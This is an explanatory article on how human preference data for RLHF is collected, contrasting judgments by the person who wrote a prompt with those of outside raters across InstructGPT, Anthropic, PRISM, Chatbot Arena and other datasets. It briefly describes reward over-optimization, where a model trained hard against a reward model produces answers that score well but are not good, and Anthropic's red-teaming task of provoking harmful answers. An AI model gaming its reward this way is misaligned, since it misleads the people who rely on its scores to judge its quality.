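# First-Person and Third-Party Judgment in Collecting Human Feedback for AI Models

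## How human feedback trains a model, and who writes and who judges

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgments of its answers. A person reads a prompt (the text someone typed to the model) and two answers, and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these picks and use them to make the model more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022, and it remains a standard part of building a chatbot.

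The person who picks the better response may have written the prompt, or may be paid to read a stranger's prompt as one item in a long queue. Developers call both kinds of pick "human preference data", and the usual training procedure treats them the same. Whether that matters depends on how often the two people would pick differently and who is right when they do.

### From comparisons to a trained model

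After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts a large model at this stage with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Developers therefore train the model on examples of instructions paired with good answers, after which it answers questions. This training doesn't settle which of two passable answers is better, and for most requests nobody can write down a rule that does, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments instead.

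Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a message telling their sister they can't come on Saturday. The model produces two answers. Answer A reads "Can't make Saturday, sorry. Speak soon." Answer B is a long, warm paragraph with an apology, a reason and a promise to make it up to her. The person who asked picks A.

A comparison is a record that a rater picked one of two answers to the same prompt, and the first step of RLHF is to collect many of them. The interfaces for doing this vary. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had paid labelers rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, gave people a slider running from "Terrible" to "Perfect". A developer can turn slider scores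 into comparisons but can't recover the scores from comparisons. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four buttons on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. Developers often leave close calls out of the training set. Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who collected Anthropic's early data, dropped every comparison where the rater had expressed only the weakest available preference, as they report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

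The second step is to fit a reward model to the comparisons. A reward model is usually a language model with its final layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. It takes in a prompt and an answer, and it puts out a score, r. To connect scores with picks, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

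The left side is the probability that a rater picks A over B, and the right side depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the reward model currently gives the short message a score of 2 and the long one a score of 1, the gap is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, the reward model predicts that a rater will pick the short message 73% of the time. With no gap the prediction would be 50%, and with a gap of 3 it would be 95%. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, so a score means little by itself. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves by shifting the scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged 0.

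Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it gives high probability to the answers people picked. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's pick. Our asker picked A, which had a probability of 0.73, so the penalty is about 0.31 and the adjustment widens the gap between the scores only a little. Had the asker picked B, the penalty would have been about 1.31, and a larger adjustment would have raised B's score relative to A's.

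When many raters judge similar pairs and disagree, these pushes balance at the point where the predicted share equals the actual share. If three raters in four pick the short message, the score gap settles near 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3-to-1 odds. Reward scores therefore predict the choices of whichever raters the developer hired or attracted. Bai and colleagues tested these predictions on comparisons the reward model had not trained on. They sorted the comparisons by score gap and measured how often the worker had picked the higher-scoring answer. For a reward model trained only on data about helpfulness, the results followed the formula's curve closely. They concluded that a model that scores well will please its users at a predictable rate, provided the crowdworkers represent those users well.

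(The same formula also ranks whole chatbots. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, give each chatbot one score, in place of a score for each answer, and fit the scores to visitors' votes. The result is a public leaderboard.)

In the third step, the developer trains the language model against the reward model. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read these answers. For InstructGPT, this step used about 31,000 customer prompts and no human labels. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because the reward model is only an approximation, and a language model trained hard enough against it will produce answers that score well but aren't good. Bai and colleagues saw this kind of failure when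 they trained a model to scores far above the range they had checked. Developers can also repeat the whole cycle, as Bai and colleagues did when they collected new comparisons on their newest models and retrained roughly every week.

Lambert describes RLHF as now one of three kinds of training that follow the first stage. The others are training on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for problems where a computer can check the result, such as mathematics. Human comparisons are now used mostly for style and subtle preferences that are hard to measure. AI models also produce much of the feedback, and according to Lambert, academic studies find that their comparisons train a model about as well as human ones do. The leading companies still guard their human comparisons, most of which come from professional workforces, as a competitive advantage. Lambert lists several open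 questions about this arrangement, including whether judgments people make at work carry over to the people who will use the model, and whether paid raters who are given a set of preferences to apply follow those instructions or fall back on their own values.

### What "preference data" runs together

The asker, the person who wrote the prompt, knows that this sister dislikes explanations and reads a long apology as a fuss. This is private context, the part of the asker's need that the prompt doesn't show. An outside rater, who judges answers to a prompt they did not write, sees only the prompt and the two messages. They pick B because it sounds kinder, which is a sensible choice given what they can see.

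The reward model now gets the same prompt and the same two answers with the opposite label, so training adjusts it in the opposite direction. In the standard set-up, its input is only the prompt and the answer, with no field for who chose the label. Nobody could tell from the training file alone which label came from the person who has to deal with the sister.

Judgments by the asker and by an outside rater differ in who wrote the prompt, whether the writer had a real need, whether the rater will use the answer, and what the rater was told to judge by. People collecting feedback can change any one of these without changing the others.

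Authorship is the easiest distinction to see, and researchers in a neighbouring field already have terms for it. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) uses "third-party" for annotators who label the feelings in a text somebody else wrote. It reviews earlier work, including Oprea and Magdy's 2019 comparison of the sarcasm authors intended with the sarcasm other people perceived. The parallel with chatbot answers is useful but loose. An author usually knows whether they were being sarcastic. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice about their sister knows her, but someone who asks about tax law may have no idea whether the answer is correct.

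A staged prompt is one that someone writes because a rating task calls for it, rather than because they need an answer. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, received a list of things to try, such as pasting in a Wikipedia article and asking questions about it, or having the model rewrite a text in capitals. If a worker makes up a prompt about a sister and a Saturday, there is no real sister whose dislike of explanations they can consider when judging the answers. They have no more to go on than a stranger would, unless they think of their own sister, which people probably do. A prompt can also be only partly staged. In some of their conversations, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to talk to the model about something important to them. Those participants wrote their prompts for the study, but may have been worrying about the subject for years.

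A person can need an answer without using it. Someone with a real Saturday problem may have phoned the sister by the time a survey shows them two drafts, so they send neither. An outside rater with a similar weekend ahead, meanwhile, might copy answer B and send it. People who use an answer have a stake in the outcome and eventually get some evidence about it, since the person who sends the message gets a reply. But the evidence usually comes too late to affect the label. A visitor to Chatbot Arena votes after reading the answers, normally before doing anything with them.

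The standard of judgment can also reverse what a choice means, even when the people and the software stay the same. Bai and colleagues ran two versions of nearly the same interface. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful and honest answer in one, and the more harmful answer in the other, where their job was to provoke bad behavior. Chatbot Arena users rate answers "based on personal preferences", according to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators read a description of an imagined user along with two answers to a coding prompt. They were told to set correctness aside and judge which answer served that user better. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that many collection protocols leave the criteria underspecified, especially when the raters are experts, and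 rely on the reward model to learn them from the choices.

In practice, who wrote a prompt does not determine the standard used to judge its answers. In the dataset behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the same participants judged answers first to prompts the researchers had supplied and then to prompts of their own, with instructions to rely solely on their own opinion. Under that instruction, an outside rater comparing the two messages reports which one they like. Under a perspective instruction, which tells the outside rater to judge as if they were the asker, the same rater would guess at a stranger's wishes, but the label would look identical in the file.

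### First-person and third-party judgment

A rating or comparison of answers is a first-person judgment if the rater wrote the prompt, and a third-party judgment if someone else did.

Both definitions depend only on who wrote the prompt. This is partly for convenience, since the people running a collection nearly always know who wrote each prompt but seldom know whether the writer needed anything or used the answer. The standard of judgment would also be a poor basis, because a designer can easily rewrite the instructions while keeping the same raters and prompts. However, "first-person" then covers quite different people. The asker with a real sister and the crowdworker who invented one both make first-person judgments. The main argument for first-person judgment is that the rater brings private context to it, but this applies only when the prompt came from a real need.

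Four well-known collections fall in quite different places. The entries on need and use are inferences from how each collection worked.

| Collection | Who wrote the prompt | Did the writer have a real need? | Will the rater use the answer? | What the rater judged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | Mostly OpenAI's customers; labelers wrote some | Probably often for customers; labelers' prompts were staged | No | The user's intention as the labeler inferred it, with helpfulness first |
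| Anthropic's helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues | The rater, a paid crowdworker | Mostly not; largely staged prompts | Only to carry on the conversation | Which answer was more helpful and honest, as the worker understood it |
| PRISM, Kirk and colleagues | The rater, a paid participant | Sometimes; the study was the occasion | Unknown | The rater's own opinion, with no guidelines |
| Chatbot Arena, Chiang and colleagues | The rater, an unpaid visitor | Unknown; visitors can type anything | Possibly | Personal preference, with no rubric |

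## Judging other people's prompts

OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts for InstructGPT, and a team of about 40 contractors ranked the models' answers. Most of the people who judged the answers did not need them for anything themselves. Ouyang and colleagues describe this process step by step.

### How InstructGPT collected its comparisons

The customers' prompts came from the Playground, a web page where people could type text to OpenAI's models and read the reply. These customers were using an early InstructGPT that OpenAI had trained only on example answers, and OpenAI showed them a recurring notice that it might train on what they typed. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates, took at most about 200 prompts per customer, and dropped training prompts that contained personally identifiable information. Nearly half of the customers' prompts were requests to generate text,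 such as a story or an advertisement. Another 12% were open-ended questions, and 11% were requests for brainstorming.

Labelers had to write the first prompts because customers rarely sent instructions to the older GPT-3, which only continued text. Some of these prompts were arbitrary tasks, and some came with worked examples. Others followed the uses that people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's models. To protect the applicants' anonymity, one labeler first turned the applications into vague task descriptions, and other labelers wrote prompts from those. Labelers' prompts were still used later, when they made up 6,623 of the 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training set, or about a fifth. Customers wrote the other 26,584. InstructGPT therefore had a mixed design. When a labeler judged a colleague's invented prompt, there was no customer's intention to interpret.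 If labelers ever judged their own prompts, they would have been making first-person judgments about an invented need.

OpenAI hired the labelers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies data workers. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded, and listed the cultural groups for which they felt able to spot offensive speech. The rough pass mark was 75% agreement with the researchers and 6 out of 7 for the written replies. Those who passed were trained and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

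For each prompt, a labeler read the answers one at a time, scored each from 1 to 7 for overall quality, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it had attempted the right task. The labeler then ranked all the answers and was encouraged to declare a tie when two seemed about equally good. OpenAI trained the reward model on these rankings.

### Guessing what the asker meant

Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to do their best to infer what the prompt's writer intended, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. They also generally told them to skip prompts that needed expertise the labelers lacked.

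The paper's appendix includes part of the instructions for the final evaluations, which, unlike the training instructions, put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. Under these instructions, a helpful answer follows the user's intention, which includes "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it." If a request is too confusing, a helpful answer asks for clarification and explains what is confusing. Labelers were also told to mark down answers that invented context. In the instructions' example, a user asks for a polite reply to an email, and the answer shouldn't say that the user is busy this time but free next weekend.

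That last rule would have helped the asker with the sister. Answer B, the long warm message, gives a reason for missing Saturday that the asker never supplied. A careful labeler would count this against B and might well pick A. Good instructions can therefore lead an outside labeler to the asker's choice without any private context. But if B had no invented reason, the labeler would again have to choose between a short message and a kind one without knowing how this sister takes apologies.

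For borderline cases, the instructions told labelers to ask themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" helping with the task. This is close to an instruction to take the asker's perspective, but labelers imagine being in the asker's situation with their own tastes rather than the asker's.

Skipping unclear prompts helps only when the labeler can see that something is missing. Labelers marked between 5% and 8% of prompts as ambiguous, depending on the dataset. They probably would not have marked the request for a message to a sister, because the request is clear even though the best answer depends on something it leaves out.

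### How often labelers agreed, and what they preferred

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two judges pick the same answer. Among the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data, it was 72.6 ± 1.5%. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same two companies, who took no screening test and contributed no training data. These held-out labelers agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. The researchers called both rates quite high, and noted that in earlier OpenAI work on summaries, researchers had agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time. The unscreened group's higher rate counts slightly against the screening test, though the test was mainly meant to find people who were good with sensitive material.

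A rough calculation gives a feel for these numbers. Ignore ties, and suppose that on every comparison each labeler has the same chance, p, of picking the answer that most labelers would pick. Two labelers agree if both pick that answer or both pick the other one, so

agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 72.6% implies that each labeler picks the more popular answer with a probability p of about 0.84. If three such labelers judged each comparison independently, the majority would pick that answer about 93% of the time, since p³ + 3p²(1 − p) is about 0.93. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, so the true gain would differ, but this gain is the main reason to pay for several raters. To save money, OpenAI collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons.

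Agreement rates and majority votes leave out the judgment of the person who wrote the prompt. If someone asks for a message to their sister and every labeler lacks the same fact about her, the labelers can all prefer a message she would hate. Adding labelers averages out lapses of attention and unusual tastes, but not ignorance they all share.

The paper's best-known result also comes from labelers judging other people's prompts. Labelers compared answers to prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to a GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time. The figure fell to 71 ± 4% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prefix that encouraged it to follow instructions. Labelers even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. Labelers who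 had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the model had not merely learned the training labelers' quirks. However, both groups were judging prompts that other people had written. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a user's intent could differ from what a labeler took the prompt to mean, and they described the model as aligned to a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

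Still, customers almost certainly found InstructGPT better too. One prompt in the paper, written in French, asks for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT started telling the story. An outside rater is a good substitute for the asker in cases like this, where only one answer does the task and choosing it takes no private context. Many of the comparisons behind InstructGPT's 85% to 15% lead were probably of this kind. Relying on an outside rater is riskier when both answers are competent and differ only in length, tone or emphasis.

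### What a developer gains from outside raters

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a newer dataset from Wang, Zeng and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA, makes fuller use of the design. It holds just over 40,000 comparisons, with prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat, two public collections of people's conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, two models from a pool of 17 wrote new answers, and three to five people judged them independently. Each rater picked one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked that neither response was valid, and explained the choice in a sentence or two.

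Because the prompts already exist, the developer can choose raters to fit them. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for questions in science and mathematics, software work experience for questions about code, and fluency for the 13 languages other than English. Over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. The project encouraged them to check facts online but banned them from using AI models. Visitors to Chatbot Arena can check facts too, but nobody pays them for the time. People also often ask coding questions because they lack expertise, so they may be unable to tell whether the code follows good practice.

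A second advantage of existing prompts is that they record what people type when no researcher is asking them to. The supply is large, and a developer can choose from it by topic, language or difficulty. Real use can include testing, though. A customer on the Playground may have been trying out an idea for a product, in which case the customer's own users would eventually read the answers.

The third advantage is that a developer can check the raters' work. When several people judge the same item, the developer can compare their judgments to spot a careless rater. When raters write down their reasons, a reviewer can see whether they read the answers. Both checks are harder when each person judges only their own conversation and no one else sees it.

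HelpSteer3-Preference handles unclear intent largely by filtering items after the ratings are collected. Wang and colleagues drop an item if even one rater marks that neither response is valid. For each remaining item, they keep the three ratings that agree most with each other. They also drop the item if those three differ by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3, which they take to mean that the task was overly subjective or that raters missed something important. Otherwise, the label is the average of the three ratings, rounded to a whole number.

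Suppose five people rate two responses to an ambiguous request. Two think the asker wants something brief and each give −2. Three think the asker wants detail and give 2, 2 and 3. The procedure keeps only the last three scores, averages them to 2.33, and records that Response 2 is better. The label doesn't reflect the two people who read the request differently. If there were only three raters, giving −2, 2 and 2, the procedure would discard the item. The reported agreement among raters is very high, at 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the researchers attribute this partly to the filtering.

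Another recent collection resolves doubt by voting. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared long research reports after a calibration exercise to help them interpret the four criteria in the same way. Each annotator saw a query above two reports and had to choose one, with no ties allowed. At least three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided. The annotation guidelines describe this redundancy as absorbing "residual ambiguity". The vote does give every pair one label, but if a query could reasonably mean two things, it selects the more common reading, which may not be the one the asker had in mind.

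### What outside raters can't recover

When labelers judge other people's prompts, the largest loss is private context, and it affects more than the choice between two answers. Early in the InstructGPT project, labelers also judged whether an answer was potentially harmful. Ouyang and colleagues dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. An insulting paragraph, for example, would be harmful if a chatbot sent it to a customer but useful to an engineer training an insult detector. The researchers instead asked narrower questions that labelers could answer from the text alone, such as whether it contained violent content.

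Preparing the data can remove still more context. HelpSteer3-Preference includes multi-turn conversations. To keep out text written by ChatGPT, Wang and colleagues had other models rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies, and the raters saw only the rewritten versions. But the asker's follow-up messages were reactions to the original replies. If someone wrote "shorter, please" after a page of text, the rater may see that request below a three-line reply.

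Privacy rules have a similar effect. OpenAI and NVIDIA both filtered out training prompts with identifying details. They were right to do so, but people who explain their situation at length are presumably more likely to include such details. The remaining prompts may therefore be the ones that give a rater the least information about the asker.

An outside rater also can't ask the person who wrote the prompt what they want. A friend helping with the message would ask "what's she like?" and have the answer in seconds. InstructGPT's labelers could ask the researchers questions, but the researchers, though they knew the labeling rules, knew no more than the labelers about what a given customer wanted. The most a labeler could do was rank an answer highly for asking for clarification, if one of the models had written one.

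Finally, raters don't face the consequences of choosing badly for the asker, because they don't send the message or run the code. Disagreeing with other people can affect them, though, since OpenAI hired raters partly based on their agreement with its researchers. Such checks catch people who click at random, but they also give conscientious raters some reason to pick the answer a typical rater would pick, even when they suspect this asker wanted something else.

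### Volunteers ranking strangers' conversations

OpenAssistant, an open project, tried to build a public alternative to the companies' private data. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers produced about 161,000 messages in 35 languages. The volunteers wrote the prompts and most of the assistant's replies, so the rankings mostly compare one human-written reply with another.

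The OpenAssistant website split each conversation into small tasks. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt, others replied as the assistant, and others ranked the replies. Someone else could write the next user message, and the project allowed that person to change the original intent or the direction of the conversation. An InstructGPT labeler could guess a customer's intention correctly, but an OpenAssistant conversation may have no single intention to guess, because "the user" may be several people in turn, none of whom needed the answer. The guidelines did ask volunteers to write questions that reflected real-life situations and needs, and to avoid prompts without a clear request, which prevented many unclear prompts.

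Rankers were told to choose the reply that best satisfied the user's request, putting accuracy and helpfulness first and leaving out their personal beliefs. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gave its 3,603 participants nearly the opposite instruction. Volunteers also graded single replies as a separate task, and were told to skip any whose validity they couldn't determine.

Kilcher and colleagues required three rankings for each set of replies because they thought preferences vary too much to rely on one person. They merged the rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. It counts how many people prefer each reply to each other reply, then accepts these results from the most lopsided to the closest, skipping any that conflict with those already accepted. Suppose two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. Everyone puts A and B above C,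 so the method accepts those results first, then accepts A above B by two votes to one. The final order, A, B, C, puts the third volunteer's first choice second and doesn't show how close the vote was.

Volunteers have no employer to please, but they decide for themselves whether to take part, so they may not be a representative group. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89% identified as male, and the median age was 26. A few very active people did a large share of the work. The trained models didn't show the uniform gains from RLHF that OpenAI had reported. Kilcher and colleagues suspected that this was partly because their reward model was trained on rankings of human-written replies but then used to score model-written ones. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether volunteers judge strangers' prompts worse than contractors do.

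### Telling the rater who is asking

One way to help raters who don't know the asker is to describe the asker to them. *From Feelings to Metrics* did this in its study of "vibe-testing", which means trying out a chatbot on one's own tasks and judging it by feel. The researchers wrote profiles of four imagined programmers, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and had AI judges decide which of two answers would suit each one better. An answer that passed the coding tests beat one that failed, and the profile mattered only when both passed or both failed.

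The AI judges' preferences depended heavily on the profile. On one set of ordinary coding problems, they compared OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B. They favored GPT-5.1 on 3% of the problems when judging for the beginner and on 91% of the same problems when judging for the advanced developer. GPT-5.1 tended to give a concise solution and the smaller model a long, tutor-like explanation, so the better answer depended on who was asking. The judges may have exaggerated the stereotypes in the profiles, but a rater who sees only the prompt still has to make an assumption about who wrote it, and here that assumption could decide nearly every comparison.

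In the same study, the six annotators, all graduate students, did the task by hand to check the AI judges. Each spent about an hour on 12 comparisons, using the profile of either a beginner or an advanced developer. On the original short prompts, pairs of students agreed 94% of the time about which answer was better overall. That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had already removed items with very long answers and items on which the AI judges disagreed.

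The students agreed much less often, only 40% of the time, on prompts rewritten to include the imagined user's circumstances. One original prompt was a single-sentence request for a function that checks whether two numbers differ at one bit position. The beginner's version is a long paragraph that mentions an introductory statistics course and includes requests for a short explanation before each block of code and a few small experiments to try afterwards. There were only 24 overlapping judgments, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

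The students' accounts are more useful than the percentage. They called the work "difficult" and "exhaustive", and several admitted to skimming long answers and relying on rules of thumb. They also struggled to tell whether an answer met a request that reflected technical preferences they didn't share or fully understand. Adding context gave them more to read and more chances to make mistakes. Because the programmers in the profiles were imaginary, nobody could ask them which answer they would have wanted.

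## Judging one's own conversation

The students in the vibe-testing study had to guess what an imaginary programmer wanted. A developer can avoid this guessing by having people judge answers to their own prompts. Anthropic, PRISM and Chatbot Arena all did this, but gave people very different reasons to write a prompt and different ways to judge the answers.

### Anthropic's two tasks

Anthropic's crowdworkers typed a message, read two answers and chose one, and the conversation continued from that answer. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 comparisons in the helpfulness task and 44,000 in a red-teaming task, in which workers tried to provoke harmful answers.

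In the helpfulness task, workers could ask for help with anything the model could do in text. The researchers mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant, but gave some direction in longer instructions. They pointed out that someone who describes a difficult personal situation may want empathy, while someone with a practical question wants a concise answer. They also told workers never to reward a false statement, and gave the example of a model that claims to have a son who is an expert on pets. Workers' choices therefore combined their own judgment with some of Anthropic's rules.

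Because red-teamers had to choose the more harmful answer, a worker who asked for help robbing a bank would pick a workable plan over a refusal. The choice is a first-person judgment, but the worker doesn't prefer the plan in any ordinary sense. A developer who wants a harmless model has to reverse the worker's choice before training on it.

The researchers gave this instruction because the chosen answer continued the conversation, so a worker who picked the harmful one could keep pushing until they had fully tricked the model. But these conversations tended to get worse as they went on, so the data contained plenty of bad behavior for a model to avoid but less good behavior for it to copy. Bai and colleagues believed this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised other developers to have workers pick the better answer instead.

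### PRISM's three kinds of conversation

Kirk and colleagues used Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023 they filled in a survey about their backgrounds, their values and how they wanted AI to behave. The participants then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

The researchers asked each participant to have six conversations, two each of three kinds. In "unguided" conversations, participants could ask about anything. In "values guided" conversations, they raised something that was important to them or represented their values. In "controversy guided" conversations, they picked a subject on which people in their community, culture or country would disagree.

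Up to four models answered the participant's first message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider. The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, because the researchers worried that people would anchor on their earlier scores. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, writing two answers to each later message, and the participant scored both. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines because they wanted to record where people's opinions differed.

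A high score in the first round also decided which model the participant would talk to next. Kirk and colleagues couldn't rule out that some people favored a "bad" model because an offensive or controversial one would be more interesting to talk to, and nobody knows how often this happened. Such a participant would be a bit like Anthropic's red-teamers, who want an answer for the sake of the conversation but wouldn't call it a good answer to their question.

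### Voting on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare answers from two anonymous models and, if they can't decide, can keep chatting with both until they prefer one. The website reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a visitor's opinion of a company is less likely to affect the vote. From April 2023 to January 2024, Chiang and colleagues received about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three per person.

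The researchers did not pay visitors, but gave them free use of more than 50 models. They also set no rubric, because they thought it would be difficult to get so many people to apply one consistently. Choosing the better of two answers seemed easier without training than giving each an absolute score.

### Who really needed an answer

None of the three projects recorded whether people needed what they asked for, but Anthropic's prompts look the most staged. The researchers suggested some requests because of what a model could learn from them, such as asking for a very short answer and then rewarding the model for keeping it short, or asking it to turn an angry email full of swearing into a friendly one. For the red-teaming task, they suggested asking why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta. An outside rater could judge the answers to these prompts as well as the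 worker who wrote them. The researchers also discouraged repetition, which they suspected drove experienced workers toward more esoteric conversations.

Meta used a similar arrangement for Llama 2, a family of models it released in 2023. Paid annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two answers to it, so their judgments were first-person, but the prompts were mostly staged.

PRISM is harder to classify. Unguided conversations tended to be about topics like recipes, travel and popular culture. The values instruction led more people to ask about relationships, religion and finding a job, and the controversy instruction led more to ask about abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict. Someone who asks about finding a job may well be looking for one. Someone who brings up abortion because a researcher asked for a controversial subject may need nothing from the answer. But even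 a staged prompt like this can come with some private context, because the person probably has an opinion on abortion that an outside rater can't see in a one-line question.

Chatbot Arena's visitors choose when to come and what to ask, so they are more likely to have a real need. Their prompts averaged 95 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with 19 in Anthropic's data. The longer prompts could come from people pasting in code or documents from their work, or from people who like to set elaborate puzzles for chatbots. Visitors must also agree to the public release of their data before they start, which gives them a good reason not to mention personal matters.

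ChatGPT's comparison mode, which *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes, probably comes closest to collecting judgments from people with a real need. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers to a question they have just asked and invites them to pick one. These users came for help, but they have no particular reason to compare the answers carefully, and some will click on either one to dismiss the request.

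### One rater per item

When people judge their own conversations, each item normally has only one rater, so the developer can't compute an agreement rate. A second person could read the conversation and choose an answer, but they would be an outside rater. If the two disagreed, the developer wouldn't know whether the user had been careless or had known something the outside rater didn't. Chiang and colleagues had experts relabel some of the Arena votes and faced the same ambiguity wherever an expert and a user disagreed.

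Developers usually check crowdworkers by carefully labeling a small set of items themselves, sending the set to every worker and seeing whose labels match. Bai and colleagues couldn't do this because their workers each wrote their own prompts. When the researchers judged about 320 of the workers' comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. They also had workers review one another's conversations, but people who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. As conversations became more sophisticated, it became harder to say which answer was better. Anthropic would have lost some of the people asking the hardest questions if it had dismissed the workers with the lowest scores.

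The researchers considered assessing workers by how well they reviewed other people's conversations instead, but the results didn't match the researchers' own impressions of who held good conversations. So they spot-checked the workers' writing, suspecting that people who wrote well and had interesting discussions would also be good judges of answers. They checked mainly about 20 workers, who had produced roughly 80% of the data. The check was sensible and took little effort, but it measured the quality of the workers' prompts more directly than that of their choices.

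Having one rater per item also makes it hard to separate the effect of the rater's taste from that of the topic. Suppose Ana asks only about recipes and gives an average score of 80, while Ben asks only about abortion and gives an average of 40. Ben may be a harsher judge, or the models may be worse at discussing abortion, either in general or with someone who has his views. If Ana and Ben were outside raters, a developer could give them the same items. Kirk and colleagues give a similar example. If men ask more questions about aliens, and GPT-4 has little information on that topic, men will appear to dislike GPT-4 in the data.

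### How the PRISM researchers separated taste from topic

One of Kirk and colleagues' partial remedies was to rank the models using only the 1,246 participants who had held equal numbers of the three kinds of conversation. This mattered because a small open model called Zephyr did well in conversations about controversies and poorly in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. Without the balancing, people who chose more conversations about controversies would have seemed to prefer Zephyr. The method doesn't balance the topics within each kind of conversation, though, so it wouldn't solve the problem in the aliens example.

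They also tested whether different groups of people ask about different things, by sorting most of the opening prompts into 22 topics and checking whether gender, age, region, ethnicity or religion predicted topic choice. After they accounted for the kind of conversation, 11% of the possible links were statistically significant, at a threshold where chance alone would produce about 1%. Older people, for example, asked more about travel and elections. But among small clusters of very similar prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as a random sample would be. Differences in topic therefore probably explain only part of the differences between groups. This is somewhat reassuring for a researcher who compares men with women, but less so for a developer who wants to know about one particular person.

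The most direct test came from 40 prompt–answer pairs that had more than one rater because different participants happened to type the same words and receive exactly the same answer. The highest and lowest scores for a pair were 35.4 points apart on average. Eight people typed "hello" and received "Hello! How can I assist you today?", and they gave it scores from 21 to 100. The slider's imprecision can't explain much of this, because people who happened to score two identical answers in the same conversation gave them scores only 5.8 points apart on average.

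These pairs show that people score the same answer very differently even when the topic is fixed. But many of the pairs are greetings, and most had only two raters. People who score an answer differently might also still make the same choice between two answers. The person who gave "hello" a 21 might give every greeting a 21 and still agree with everyone else about which of two greetings is better.

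A developer could adjust for harsh scorers by putting each person's scores on a common scale. However, Kirk and colleagues point out that some people may score everything low because all the models serve them badly, and the adjustment would hide their dissatisfaction. They say their data can't distinguish these people from harsh scorers. Raw and adjusted scores ranked the models in the same order.

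### Estimating reliability without a second rater

If many people have compared the same two models, a developer can learn something about a rater without a second opinion on the same conversation. Chiang and colleagues use such comparisons to look for suspicious visitors. Suppose 99 people have compared two models, and nine of them preferred the weaker one. If a new visitor votes for the weaker model, the method gives that vote a value of (1 + 9)/(99 + 1), or 0.10, which is roughly how often such a vote occurs. A single vote like this is not evidence of a problem, but a long run of them could come from a bot or from somebody trying to raise a model's rank on the leaderboard.

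Cai and Li develop a similar idea into a way to grade ordinary users. They assume that people who read both answers will usually prefer the stronger model's, while people who don't read them will choose at random.

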